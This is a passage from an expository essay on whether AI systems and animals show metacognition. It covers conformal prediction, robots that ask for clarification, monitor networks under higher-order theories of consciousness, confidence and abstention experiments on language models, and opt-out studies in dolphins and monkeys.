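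The method needs no assumption about the data. If the working rate falls below 0, the range becomes infinite, the next prediction cannot miss and the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the range is empty, the next prediction must miss and the rate falls. The rate therefore stays close to the range from 0 to 1, so the share of misses must approach the target. With the settings above, it must be within 9.1 percentage points of 10 per cent after 1,000 predictions, and within 0.91 points after 10,000. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the extensions that allow for milder departures from exchangeability no longer apply when the data may shift in arbitrary and unknown ways, but this online method still offers a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over the stream of data.

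Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices, with a step size of 0.005. Each day they predicted how volatile a stock would be, took the threshold from the previous 1,250 trading days and aimed for 90 per cent coverage. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed-rate version failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company. The adaptive version's coverage, averaged over two years at a time, stayed within the variation expected from independent errors at a rate of 10 per cent. They plotted four of the twelve stocks they examined, choosing those on which the fixed-rate version clearly failed, but the adaptive version performed well on all twelve.

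The system changes how it computes its estimate when conditions change, without an engineer intervening, so it passes the strong test of flexibility, as the adaptive Kalman filter did. Engineering gives some support to anyone who finds this absurd. *CoCoNav* (2026) uses a related method to steer robots through crowds, and its update has proportional and integral terms, like those industrial controllers use to regulate temperature or pressure. The designers also fix the target and the step size, so the method responds to changes in conditions but not in goals. For example, it cannot treat a miss as more serious because the passenger has a plane to catch. The strong test accepts a response to either conditions or goals, so excluding this method would mean requiring both.

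### The wrapper and the auditor

The threshold of 6 minutes summarises the errors that this program made on 19 trips, so it looks more like self-knowledge than anything in the plain Kalman filter, whose variance comes from the engineer's settings. The threshold also does well on Shea's test for metarepresentation. Each calibration score compares a prediction with the true time, so whether the score is correct depends on what the prediction represents. If the program gave its predictions in seconds and the calibration routine read them as minutes, the threshold would be wrong.

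But the routine that computes the threshold has no access to the model's internals. Gibbs and Candès call their framework a "general wrapper" for any black-box method. It needs only the model's predictions and the true answers, so it would work equally well on predictions from an experienced dispatcher. Suppose the city sends an auditor who writes down 19 predictions and the actual times, does the same arithmetic and posts a notice that the program is within 6 minutes nine times in ten. Nobody would call the notice the program's knowledge of itself, yet the wrapper computes the same figure from the same data.

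A defender of the wrapper can reply that the wrapper is part of the system and the auditor is not. Nelson and Narens's scheme separates the meta level from the object level, so it allows one part of a system to monitor another. However, an engineer could type the auditor's 6 into the program, and the output would then be identical to the wrapper's. If self-knowledge depends on whether a routine inside the program or a person outside it did the sum, it depends on a trivial difference.

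A better reason for treating two parts as one system is that each affects the other. The split conformal wrapper monitors the model but never controls it, since the model would predict the same time for the next trip without the wrapper. In the adaptive version, misses change the wrapper's later ranges but not the model.

The comparison with the auditor could also rule out some ordinary cases of learning about oneself. A driver who notes down her own guesses for a month, and finds that she is usually within 6 minutes, has used only information that an auditor could have used. Most people would still say that she had learned something about herself. Under Stoljar's requirement of a distinctive process, this would not count as introspection, but it could still count as metacognition. She differs from the auditor because she takes the record to be hers. Nothing in the wrapper corresponds to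 this. If an engineer loaded another model's errors by mistake, the routine would compute a threshold from them in the same way.

So the wrapper lacks the strong form of metarepresentation, and whether it has the weak form is disputed. The adaptive version is the stronger candidate, because it registers whether its last range was right. Figdor objected that the brain produces no error signal when a prediction succeeds, but the adaptive version changes its working error rate after both hits and misses.

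### A robot that asks which bowl

A conformal predictor on its own only outputs a set. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, connected one to a robot that follows instructions in ordinary language. In their example, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The language model gives each letter a probability, and the program keeps every option whose probability passes a threshold computed from 400 calibration scenarios labelled with the right answer. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose among them. The method is called KnowNo, from "know when you don't know".

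In tasks with several steps, the robot's early actions change the situations it meets later, so the steps are not exchangeable. The researchers therefore treat each whole task as a single case and score it by its worst step, so that the guarantee covers the entire plan. The guarantee holds only if the person always answers correctly and the new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios.

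The experiments compared KnowNo with two alternatives. Simple Set takes options from most to least likely until the language model's probabilities for them add up to a chosen total, with no calibration. No Help always carries out the most likely option. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences in 50 trials, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. In the other, a mobile robot picked up or threw away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85 per cent.

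| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, No Help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo reached its target success rate for plans in both tests and asked for help less often than Simple Set. In the kitchen, it completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and the robot sometimes failed to carry out the right one.

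In the kitchen, No Help was right on 62 per cent of tasks. A robot that acted like No Help but asked about a random 67 per cent of the tasks, and always learned the right action when it asked, would be right on about 87 per cent, the same as KnowNo. The comparison is somewhat unfair to KnowNo, because its human helper could choose only from the options in the set and otherwise stopped the robot. Even so, KnowNo's questions were much less concentrated on wrong plans than the referrals of uncertain retinal images were on wrong diagnoses.

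Ren and colleagues also replaced their language model, Google's PaLM 2, with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The plans were still right 87 per cent of the time, but the robot had to ask for help in 86 per cent of cases. With a weaker model, the wrapper keeps the error rate down by making the robot ask more often, just as the sets of a useless digit classifier grow to nine digits.

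KnowNo passes the strong test of behavioural control, because the robot stops and seeks information when its set is too large. The set also shapes the question, since the person hears which options are left. However, the robot may be asking because the instruction is unclear or because its language model is poor, and the size of the set does not distinguish these causes. Even a careful listener would ask which bowl the speaker meant if the instruction left that open, but a better language model would remove the need to ask about a clear instruction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of a planner's uncertainty.

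The robot asks its question in words, but this does not show that it has the strong form of metarepresentation, because it decides whether to ask by counting the options in the set. It would ask in the same way whether or not the language model could describe itself as unsure.

### Later robots

Ambiguous wording should make the set larger, and *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The paper uses 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ only in clarity, such as pouring coffee into "a ceramic mug" or "a mug" when there are several mugs. KnowNo's set was larger for the ambiguous version in between 1 and 40 per cent of the pairs, depending on the language model. Most combinations of method and model led the robot to ask for help almost always or almost never, probably because the models, especially GPT models, gave nearly all their probability to one option.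 Telling the model to label its choice as certain or uncertain gave more accurate results in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues did reproduce the original result on KnowNo's own, simpler tasks with GPT-3.5, finding a success rate of 79 per cent with help on 80 per cent of tasks.

The language models in that test, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old, but newer models still have the problem. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examines cases in which GPT-5.4, planning for a robot, acted when it should have abstained. In 287 of them, it could not see the object it needed, so it proposed a search and planned the remaining steps as though the object would be found. In 180, it turned contradictory instructions into an ordinary plan. In 110, it treated words such as "favourite" as visible properties of an object instead of asking whose favourite was meant.

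Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, change the planner itself. During training they repeatedly compute the conformal threshold from the current model and penalise the model whenever its set contains a rival action as well as the right one. The model learns to give rivals less probability, so the sets shrink and the robot asks for help less often than with the other training methods they tried. They calibrate the finished model afresh, which preserves the guarantee. This bears on the wrapper problem, because the threshold now influences the model during training. Once the robot is at work, though, the wrapper is as separate as before.

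Many newer robots use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, rather than choosing from a list of actions, and its mistakes build up gradually. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, calibrated conformal thresholds on such a robot so that it would miss at most 20 per cent of the steps at which an expert judged that it needed help. In familiar scenes, a threshold on the entropy of the network's outputs caught 82 per cent of these steps, which was within the limit. But only 32 per cent of the requests for help it triggered came at steps that needed help, and its decisions were right 48 per cent of the time. A small network trained on the same kind of signals was right 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the objects and added unfamiliar ones, the conformal guarantee no longer applied, and the threshold was right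 on 45 per cent of steps, with many needless requests.

Some designs of 2026 address these weaknesses:

- *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold on whole runs of a task, because one doubtful movement can spoil everything after it.
- *FailureSpot* (2026) sets the threshold of a failure alarm on successful runs of familiar tasks and then tests it on tasks the alarm has not met, which is a direct test of transfer.
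- *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) has a robot ask which object a person means. Its conformal method identified the right object more often than KnowNo for every number of questions allowed.
- *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) does without a conformal guarantee. Before moving, the robot chooses whether to act, think for longer or decline. On one standard set of tasks it detected 80 per cent of failures in advance and wrongly declined 12 per cent of the tasks it could have done.

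The simplest systems of each kind do as follows on the criteria. The person who answers the robot's questions is outside the system.

| Criterion | Split conformal predictor | Adaptive conformal predictor | KnowNo robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Transfer, weak | Pass only if the score varies usefully with the input | Same | Depends on the language model |
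| Transfer, strong | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Metarepresentation, weak | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Metarepresentation, strong | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Behavioural control, weak | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Behavioural control, strong | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The adaptive predictor passes the weak test of control because when a range misses the true value, the next range changes. KnowNo fails the strong test of flexibility because its threshold stays fixed and it has only one response to doubt. When its calibrated estimate shows uncertainty, the system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can either ask the person to clarify the instruction or retrain the part of the robot that controls its movements, which changes what the robot can do. This comes closer to the second function that Shea and colleagues give to system 2 metacognition, working out how to respond to a particular doubt. But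 the designers chose the available responses in advance and assumed that the robot always predicted the results of its actions accurately.

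## A second network trained to judge the first

Engineers can train a second network to read the first network's internal activity and estimate how reliable that activity is. Such a network can both learn from the first network's errors and work from its internal activity, whereas a conformal wrapper learns only from a model's past errors and Monte Carlo dropout works inside the model without learning from its errors. Some theories of consciousness require something very similar to this second network.

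### Telling perception from noise

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, focus on one version, perceptual reality monitoring. Hakwan Lau, who co-wrote the 2017 review that tied self-monitoring to consciousness, is among its advocates. Activity in the visual system can come from an object in view, imagination, memory or random noise. The theory proposes that a mechanism automatically judges the source, and that a perception becomes conscious when the mechanism classes it as reliable.

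Its supporters cite a 2006 experiment in which Lau and Richard Passingham flashed shapes on a screen and quickly followed each with a second image that made it hard to see. At two of the delays between the images, people identified the shapes equally well, but at one of these they more often said they had seen the shape instead of guessing. If seeing can vary while performance stays the same, it may depend on a judgement about the visual signal as well as on the signal.

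Butlin and colleagues derived 14 "indicator properties" from this and other theories, and they argue that an AI system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. One indicator, HOT-2, is "Metacognitive monitoring distinguishing reliable perceptual representations from noise".

### Building the monitor

In the design they describe, a perceptual network turns images or sounds into patterns of activation, layer by layer. Beside each layer sits a separate network, here called the monitor, which takes that layer's activations as input and outputs one number, the probability that the layer's representation is accurate. They suggest several ways to train it:

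- **From known errors.** If the errors come from noise inside the network, engineers can average its activations over time and treat the average as the truth. They can also check one sense against another, for example by using a camera to find out whether a barking sound came from a dog.
- **From prediction.** The monitor learns to forecast the next activations from earlier ones. A falling ball is easier to predict than a hallucination caused by random noise, so poor forecasts count against a perception.
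- **From forgeries.** Another network generates fake perceptions with matching sensory data, and the monitor learns to tell them from real ones.

Butlin and colleagues judged standard machine-learning methods sufficient for most elements of the theory, although they knew of no attempt to implement it.

Engineers have built simpler monitors for practical reasons. *Machine metacognition improves classification performance and uncertainty quantification* describes a network trained on 10,000 skin images to recognise melanoma. For each new image, a separate procedure finds the training images that produce the most similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer and measures how consistent that neighbourhood is. A final classifier did substantially better with this measure and the network's ordinary output than with the output alone, especially where the network had been confident and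 wrong. Because the measure goes into the diagnosis, it is hard to say whether the measure monitors the network or just adds evidence about the skin.

A trained monitor comes closer to Proust's account of the brain than any of the simpler systems do, because it evaluates a process from the activity that implements it and learns from past outcomes how that activity relates to success. It also meets Shea's test for metarepresentation, since whether its score is correct depends on what the first network's activations represent.

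The monitor also comes closer than the ensemble's formula or the dropout routine to the distinctive process that Stoljar requires for introspection, because the formula and the routine work just as well on other systems' networks. A monitor trained on one network would be of little use on another, even one trained on the same images, because the units of the two networks would play different roles. But nothing in the monitor identifies the activations as its own system's. If engineers had trained it on another system's network, it would judge that network in the same way.

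### Whether simple systems meet HOT-2

As worded, HOT-2 requires neither a second network nor any learning. A Kalman filter that rejects readings too far from its prediction separates reliable readings from noise, and its sensor supplies the noisy perception that a companion indicator, HOT-1, requires. The plain filter is a weaker candidate, because it would compute the same variance whatever the readings were. An ensemble or a network with dropout produces an uncertainty estimate that tends to rise on corrupted images, and a threshold on that estimate would separate reliable classifications from unreliable ones.

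One could exclude these systems by appealing to the word "metacognitive" in HOT-2, but then HOT-2 could not help decide what metacognition is. Butlin and colleagues accept that their descriptions contain ambiguities, but write that more precise ones would go well beyond what the theories claim and usually have less evidence behind them.

They are not committed to calling the filter conscious, because they treat the indicators as cumulative evidence. The theory also requires more than HOT-2, since its advocates hold that a monitor matters only if its output reaches a system that forms beliefs and makes decisions.

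### What HOT-3 adds

HOT-3 requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, and a strong disposition to update its beliefs according to the monitor's output. Butlin and colleagues sketch how to build this disposition with a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer weights each piece of information by its relevance to the current goal. Their version would also multiply that weight by the monitor's number.

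Suppose an agent deciding whether to cross a road hears a faint engine noise, with a relevance of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, and clearly sees that the road is empty, with a relevance of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.95. Multiplying relevance by reliability gives 0.09 for the noise and 0.475 for the view, so the view counts about five times as much. The Kalman gain similarly sets how far a reading moves the estimate.

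In this design the decision-making network cannot change the monitor's output. Butlin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it would explain why illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after we have measured them. But Kammerer and Frankish used this persistence to illustrate the inflexible end of their scale. A theory that explains the force of conscious experience by a monitor whose output the agent cannot change therefore conflicts with the idea that flexibility is a mark of metacognition, unless the flexibility lies in how the agent uses that output.

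HOT-3's requirement of a general system excludes most of the simple cases. The software that refers uncertain retinal images to a doctor has only one possible response, and the canal filter has no beliefs about anything except the boat. The robot that detours past a pillar is harder to exclude. Butlin and colleagues suggest that reasoning about means to an end may be enough for belief in this context, and the robot's planner does compare routes as means of reaching the dock. But the robot lacks the generality that HOT-3 requires, because on the view of belief behind HOT-3, any belief can in principle bear on any other and on any decision, whereas the robot's estimates affect only where it drives. We could narrow this difference in scope by adding tasks one at a time, without changing how the robot handles uncertainty.

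Researchers can test whether an agent relies on a monitor by removing it. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI? (2025)* describes a trained agent with a self-model, which represents the agent's internal state. The researchers tested the agent with the self-model intact and with its output replaced by zeros, leaving the part that chooses actions unchanged. They predicted that without the self-model the agent would do the task as well as before but would be worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They report that the agent's confidence judgements did depend on the self-model.

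### Noticing a mistake

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming distinguished uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own answer. His paper with Nathaniel Daw, *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, compares several models of confidence and describes what a separate monitor can do that a single source of evidence cannot. In the first-order model, one internal signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it.

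Suppose a person watches dots that drift either left or right, each equally often. The dots produce an internal signal *x* that averages −1 for left and +1 for right, with a standard deviation of 1, and the person answers "right" whenever *x* is above 0. By Bayes' rule,

P(right | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)).

At a signal of *x* = 0.4, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.69. Confidence falls as the signal weakens, reaching 0.5 at *x* = 0, and below 0 the person answers "left". With two options, first-order confidence in the chosen answer therefore cannot fall below 0.5, so such a person could be unsure but could never conclude that they had just made a mistake. People often do reach that conclusion, for example when they press the wrong key and know it at once.

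In the second-order model, one signal drives the answer and another drives the confidence. The confidence stage has only its own signal, the answer, and an estimate of how reliable such answers are. Suppose both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and, for simplicity, independent noise, and the person answers "right" while the confidence signal is −1.5.

1. Answers based on a signal this noisy are correct 84 per cent of the time, so the answer "right" favours right by 0.84 to 0.16, or 5.3 to 1.
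2. The confidence signal favours left. The odds it gives for right are e^(2 × −1.5), or 0.05 to 1.
3. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.26 to 1, which is a probability of 0.21.

The person has just answered "right" and now thinks there is a 79 per cent chance that this answer was wrong. If the confidence signal had been exactly 0, favouring neither side, their confidence would have been 0.84, because they would have relied on how often their answers are correct.

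A system can also notice a mistake using a single stream of evidence. In what Fleming and Daw call the post-decisional model, evidence keeps arriving after the answer, and confidence can then fall below one half. The phone that announced "you are in the bakery" with a probability of 0.69 could do this. If later signals moved the peak of its curve to 8 metres on the café side of the wall, and the standard deviation stayed at 10 metres, the probability that the announcement was correct would fall to 0.21, the same as in the example.

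The second-order model differs in treating the person's own answer as evidence. It predicts that people's confidence ratings will separate their right answers from their wrong ones better when made after answering than before. Siedlecka and colleagues had tested this in 2016 by asking people whether a word solved an anagram they had studied, and having them rate their confidence either before or after deciding. Ratings made afterwards separated right answers from wrong ones better.

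In the model, the person detects fewer errors as the two signals become more alike, and if the signals are identical the model becomes first-order again. So a monitor gains little from the same evidence that a well-trained network has already used for its answer. It needs evidence that the network didn't use, which the melanoma system's comparison with training images seems to have provided.

Fleming and Daw introduce the second-order model with two people, one who answers and one who judges how likely the answer is to be correct. They then apply the same formulas to a single person, and describe self-evaluation as computationally equivalent to inferring someone else's performance. The two cases differ in how closely the signals correlate. On this account, the process by which people judge their own answers would not satisfy Stoljar's requirement, and it doesn't involve representing the answer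 as one's own. A critic who rejects the monitor for either reason may have to reject a leading model of human confidence too.

### Measuring confidence in language models

Each system so far has had one task, which is why all of them failed the strong test of transfer. A language model has a better chance because it answers questions on almost any subject with a single network and can express its confidence about all of them in the same words. Researchers can ask the model how sure it is or look at the probability it gives to each possible answer. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that these probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence.

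Sensitivity depends on how well a subject does the task, which makes models difficult to compare. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses a correction from psychology. A standard measure of performance on a two-way task is d′. If a subject says "positive" to 84 per cent of positive sentences and to 16 per cent of negative ones, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal rater would need to produce the subject's confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the answers. If meta-d′ is 1.5 and d′ is 2, the ratio is 0.75.

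They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025 and no longer their developers' newest models. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90 and was reliably below 1 in every case.

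The corrected measure did not differ significantly between tasks for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, but Mistral's varied by up to 0.20. The uncorrected measure, the probability that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, mostly followed how well the models did on the tasks, with a correlation of 0.9.

In Fleming and Daw's first-order model, these ratios cannot exceed 1, because confidence is based on no information that the answer lacked. They often found ratios above 1 in people, which suggests that human confidence can draw on further evidence. The three language models showed no sign of this, but a second-order system with a noisy confidence signal would also score below 1.

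The results are encouraging for strong transfer but do not establish it. Ratings were informative on all three tasks, which was not true of any of the simpler systems. But a common scale also requires a rating of 4 to mean the same chance of being right on each task, and the ratio does not measure that. The models also used the full range of the scale only for the positive and negative sentences, and on the other tasks Mistral gave nearly all its ratings at just two points.

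### Adjusting to risk

In a second set of experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong, but not how sure to be before giving it. In signal detection theory, a subject answers "positive" when its internal evidence exceeds a criterion, and a cautious subject raises the criterion. For a subject with a d′ of 2, raising the criterion from 0 to 0.6 reduces false positives from 16 to about 5 per 100 negative sentences, but increases misses from 16 to about 34 per 100 positive sentences.

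GPT-5 shifted its criterion in the cautious direction on every task, to below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. The other two models also shifted in the cautious direction in most cases, though several of their shifts were small. Replacing some risky answers at random would have lowered d′, but the risk instruction made no clear difference to d′ in 23 of 27 comparisons, so the models were apparently changing their answers mainly where the evidence was weak.

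This is the best evidence so far for the strong form of flexibility in a system that nobody retrained or retuned between conditions. The adaptive Kalman filter also changes how it computes its estimate, but it only follows one rule for responding to surprising readings. GPT-5 determined how to use its uncertainty from a description of what was at stake.

### Declining to answer

To meet the strong form of behavioural control, a system has to act on its doubt in some way other than changing its answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four language models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the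 models to take it if no answer was clearly correct.

The models tended to abstain on questions where their original confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as rival explanations, such as the wording or topic of a question or how easily outside sources could answer it. It was measured before the models could abstain, so the option to abstain could not have influenced it. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4 per cent of questions and was left out of the analysis.

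To test for causation, the researchers compared the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with those on 25 where it favoured one only slightly. The difference gave them a direction in the network's activity. Adding a small amount of it while Gemma answered new questions made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the direction was defined partly by how little the model favoured abstaining. Adding it might change the model's tendency to answer without changing its confidence. In a further experiment, models instructed to abstain below a stated level of confidence adjusted their behaviour as the level changed.

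Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted tests in which animals can decline a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen, and the aim is for the pair to get as many right as possible. A model could do fairly well by delegating questions that look difficult to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for features such as topic, length and human ratings of difficulty, which in effect ruled out the shortcut of giving a low rating whenever the light is faint.

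With these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer was at most 0.3, across 17 models and four sets of questions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate who had been right every time, which suggests that training had given them habits that interfered with using their confidence. The more recent of these 2024 and 2025 models did better, so the scores probably understate what newer models can do.

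| Criterion | Monitor alone | Language models in these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility, weak | Pass | Pass |
| Flexibility, strong | Fail | Pass, most clearly GPT-5 |
| Transfer, weak | Pass if its training succeeds | Pass |
| Transfer, strong | Fail | Disputed |
| Metarepresentation, weak | Disputed, with only Figdor's objection left once something uses its output | Disputed |
| Metarepresentation, strong | Fail | Disputed |
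| Behavioural control, weak | Fail | Pass |
| Behavioural control, strong | Fail | Pass, though weakly in many models |

### Whether the models represent their own states

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists metacognition among ten faculties of a generally intelligent system. It defines metacognition as a system's knowledge of its own cognitive processes and its ability to monitor and control them, but assesses each faculty by what a system can accomplish, whatever the mechanism. Servajean and Servajean also decline to say whether their models monitor themselves. Assessing only performance suits a user who needs to know when to trust an answer, but it cannot settle whether a system meets the criterion of metarepresentation, just as one cannot tell from a Kalman filter's output whether the program contains a variance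 or a stored list of gains.

A model that rates its confidence after answering may be judging the answer as any reader could. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was, and a different model could have rated the same text. Stated confidence still helped to predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the probability of its answer, although it was worse than that probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Fleming and Daw's idea of a separate evaluation. But Steyvers and Peters doubt that language models form such evaluations unless their design or instructions call for them, and note that models tend to confuse their own beliefs with those of other speakers.

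*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tests HOT-3 in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The researchers asked each model factual questions after a misleading statement, such as a claim that an encyclopedia names Fiat as the maker of a Nissan car. While the model reasoned, they measured how strongly its activations represented each of the two answers. When they strengthened the answer the model had not chosen, its decision moved towards that answer in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

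They then tested whether the models could report these strengths. Each model saw 30 questions, labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly one of the answers had been present, and then had to label new questions. The prompt called the label a "brain activation" score and did not explain it. Accuracy was between 34 and 54 per cent, compared with 33 for guessing. When the researchers inserted the activity for the wrong answer into Gemma without changing the text, it gave that answer the top label on 47 per cent of factual questions, up from 17. Gemma's labels therefore depended on its internal state, which a reader of the same text could not have known.

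The researchers call this evidence of monitoring preliminary. HOT-3 also requires the agent to revise its beliefs in response to its monitoring, and they leave open how the models would do this. A model can also give the right label without understanding what it is labelling. Gemma may only be sorting its states into types without classing them as mental, which is enough for Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition. Its success therefore supports the weak form of metarepresentation. The strong form requires the model to take the labels to be about its own beliefs, and the test can't show whether it does.

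## Animals that decline difficult trials

Researchers can ask a language model to label its own states, though the labels may be hard to interpret. They cannot ask this of a dolphin or a monkey, so psychologists give the animal an opt-out, a response that lets it decline a trial instead of answering. Opt-out experiments are the standard evidence for metacognition in other species, so they are a good check on whether the four criteria exclude too much.

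### A dolphin at the limit of its hearing

The first such experiment dates from 1995 and tested a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. According to Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, Natua heard a tone of 2,100 hertz on half the trials and had to press one paddle. On the other half he heard a lower tone, from 1,200 to 2,099 hertz, and had to press another. A third paddle let him decline the trial and move on to an easy one.

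Natua's threshold, the pitch at which he was as likely to call a tone high as low, was about 2,080 hertz, and he used the third paddle most near 2,085. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tone rated these behaviours, and their ratings of his hesitation rose and fell with pitch much as his use of the third paddle did.

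This looks like doubt, but Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, shows that several other mechanisms could have produced it:

- **Reward history.** Natua made most of his mistakes on tones just below 2,100 hertz, so those tones brought him few rewards. He may simply have learned to press the third paddle for tones in that range.
- **His own behaviour as a cue.** Animals waver when they do not know how to respond. Natua could have learned that wavering goes with missed rewards, and pressed the third paddle whenever he wavered.
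- **Response competition.** All three paddles were available at once. An easy tone gives the animal a strong tendency to press the right paddle, which crowds out the third. A hard tone gives it no strong tendency, so the third paddle wins by default.

To test whether the dolphin has learned to avoid particular tones, Hampton suggests moving it to a new range, for example by having it tell 3,100 hertz from anything between 2,200 and 3,099. An animal that had learned this way would have to learn again which tones to avoid.

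### How reward history can produce an opt-out curve

Several researchers have built mathematical models of the reward-history explanation. As Smith and colleagues describe these models, the simulated animal stores a strength for each response to each internal impression, and makes whichever response is strongest for the current impression. Rewards and errors change the strengths.

A simplified version shows how this works on a task that macaques do, in which they judge whether a box of dots is sparse or dense. There are 60 densities. Levels 1 to 30 count as sparse and the rest as dense. Suppose the animal's impression of the density, *x*, is typically off by 4 levels. After long training, the strength of the better answer is roughly how often it has earned a reward for that impression,

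Φ(|x − 30.5| / 4),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. This is 0.5 for an impression exactly on the boundary and 0.75 for one 2.7 levels away. If declining has a constant strength of 0.75, the model declines whenever its impression falls between 27.8 and 33.2. It therefore declines about 50 per cent of trials at level 30, 22 per cent at level 25, 2 or 3 per cent at level 20 and almost none at level 15. The result is a peak at the boundary, like Natua's.

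The strength in this model is also the probability that the answer is correct, given the impression, which Fleming and Daw call first-order confidence. An animal that monitored its own confidence and declined whenever it fell below 75 per cent would produce the same curve, so the curve cannot show whether an animal monitors its confidence. Smith and colleagues similarly object that the models would fit the choices of a fully conscious person just as well.

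They also argue that Natua cannot have learned a separate response to tones of 2,085 hertz, because he could hardly tell them from 2,100-hertz tones. This is less convincing, because the model above never identifies a level exactly. It attaches its responses to noisy impressions, and the noise gives the curve its shape.

### A memory test with nothing to look at

Hampton's own 2001 experiment ruled out most of these alternatives. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from among others. Hampton lengthened the delay until they were right only some of the time. On some trials, after the delay but before the test pictures appeared, the monkeys could accept the test and earn a favoured food if they answered correctly, or decline it and receive a less desirable food for certain. On other trials they had to take the test.

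Comparing a monkey's accuracy on accepted and compulsory tests shows whether it declines the trials it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose each test offers four pictures, and in 100 trials a monkey remembers the right picture on 60 and guesses on 40. It will get about 70 right if it has to take them all. If it declines 30 trials at random, it will still be right on about 70 per cent of the rest. But if it has forgotten the picture on all 30 of the trials it declines, its accuracy on the other 70 rises to about 89 per cent. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on the tests they accepted than on compulsory ones. They declined more often after longer delays, and declined the great majority of tests when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

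The pictures changed every day, so the monkeys had no history of reward with them. They chose before seeing the test, so they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over it, and the option to decline did not compete with an answer. The length of the delay cannot have been their only cue either, because Smith and colleagues report that the monkeys sometimes accepted a test after a fairly long delay and then did well. Hampton mentions one remaining possibility, that a monkey recognises whether it is in an attentive state, perhaps from its posture or arousal. But this would explain the trials with no picture only if seeing a picture triggered that state.

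*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a later experiment in which a monkey still used the opt-out appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses to the brain. The pulses gave the monkey no outside cue that its memory was worse.

### Taking confidence to a new task

Researchers introduced transfer tests to answer the reward-history explanation. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006), in *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, tested macaques that had learned to rate their confidence on perceptual tasks by betting. After answering, but before finding out whether it was right, a monkey bet a large or small number of tokens, which it later exchanged for food. The monkeys bet appropriately straight away on a new perceptual task and a memory task.

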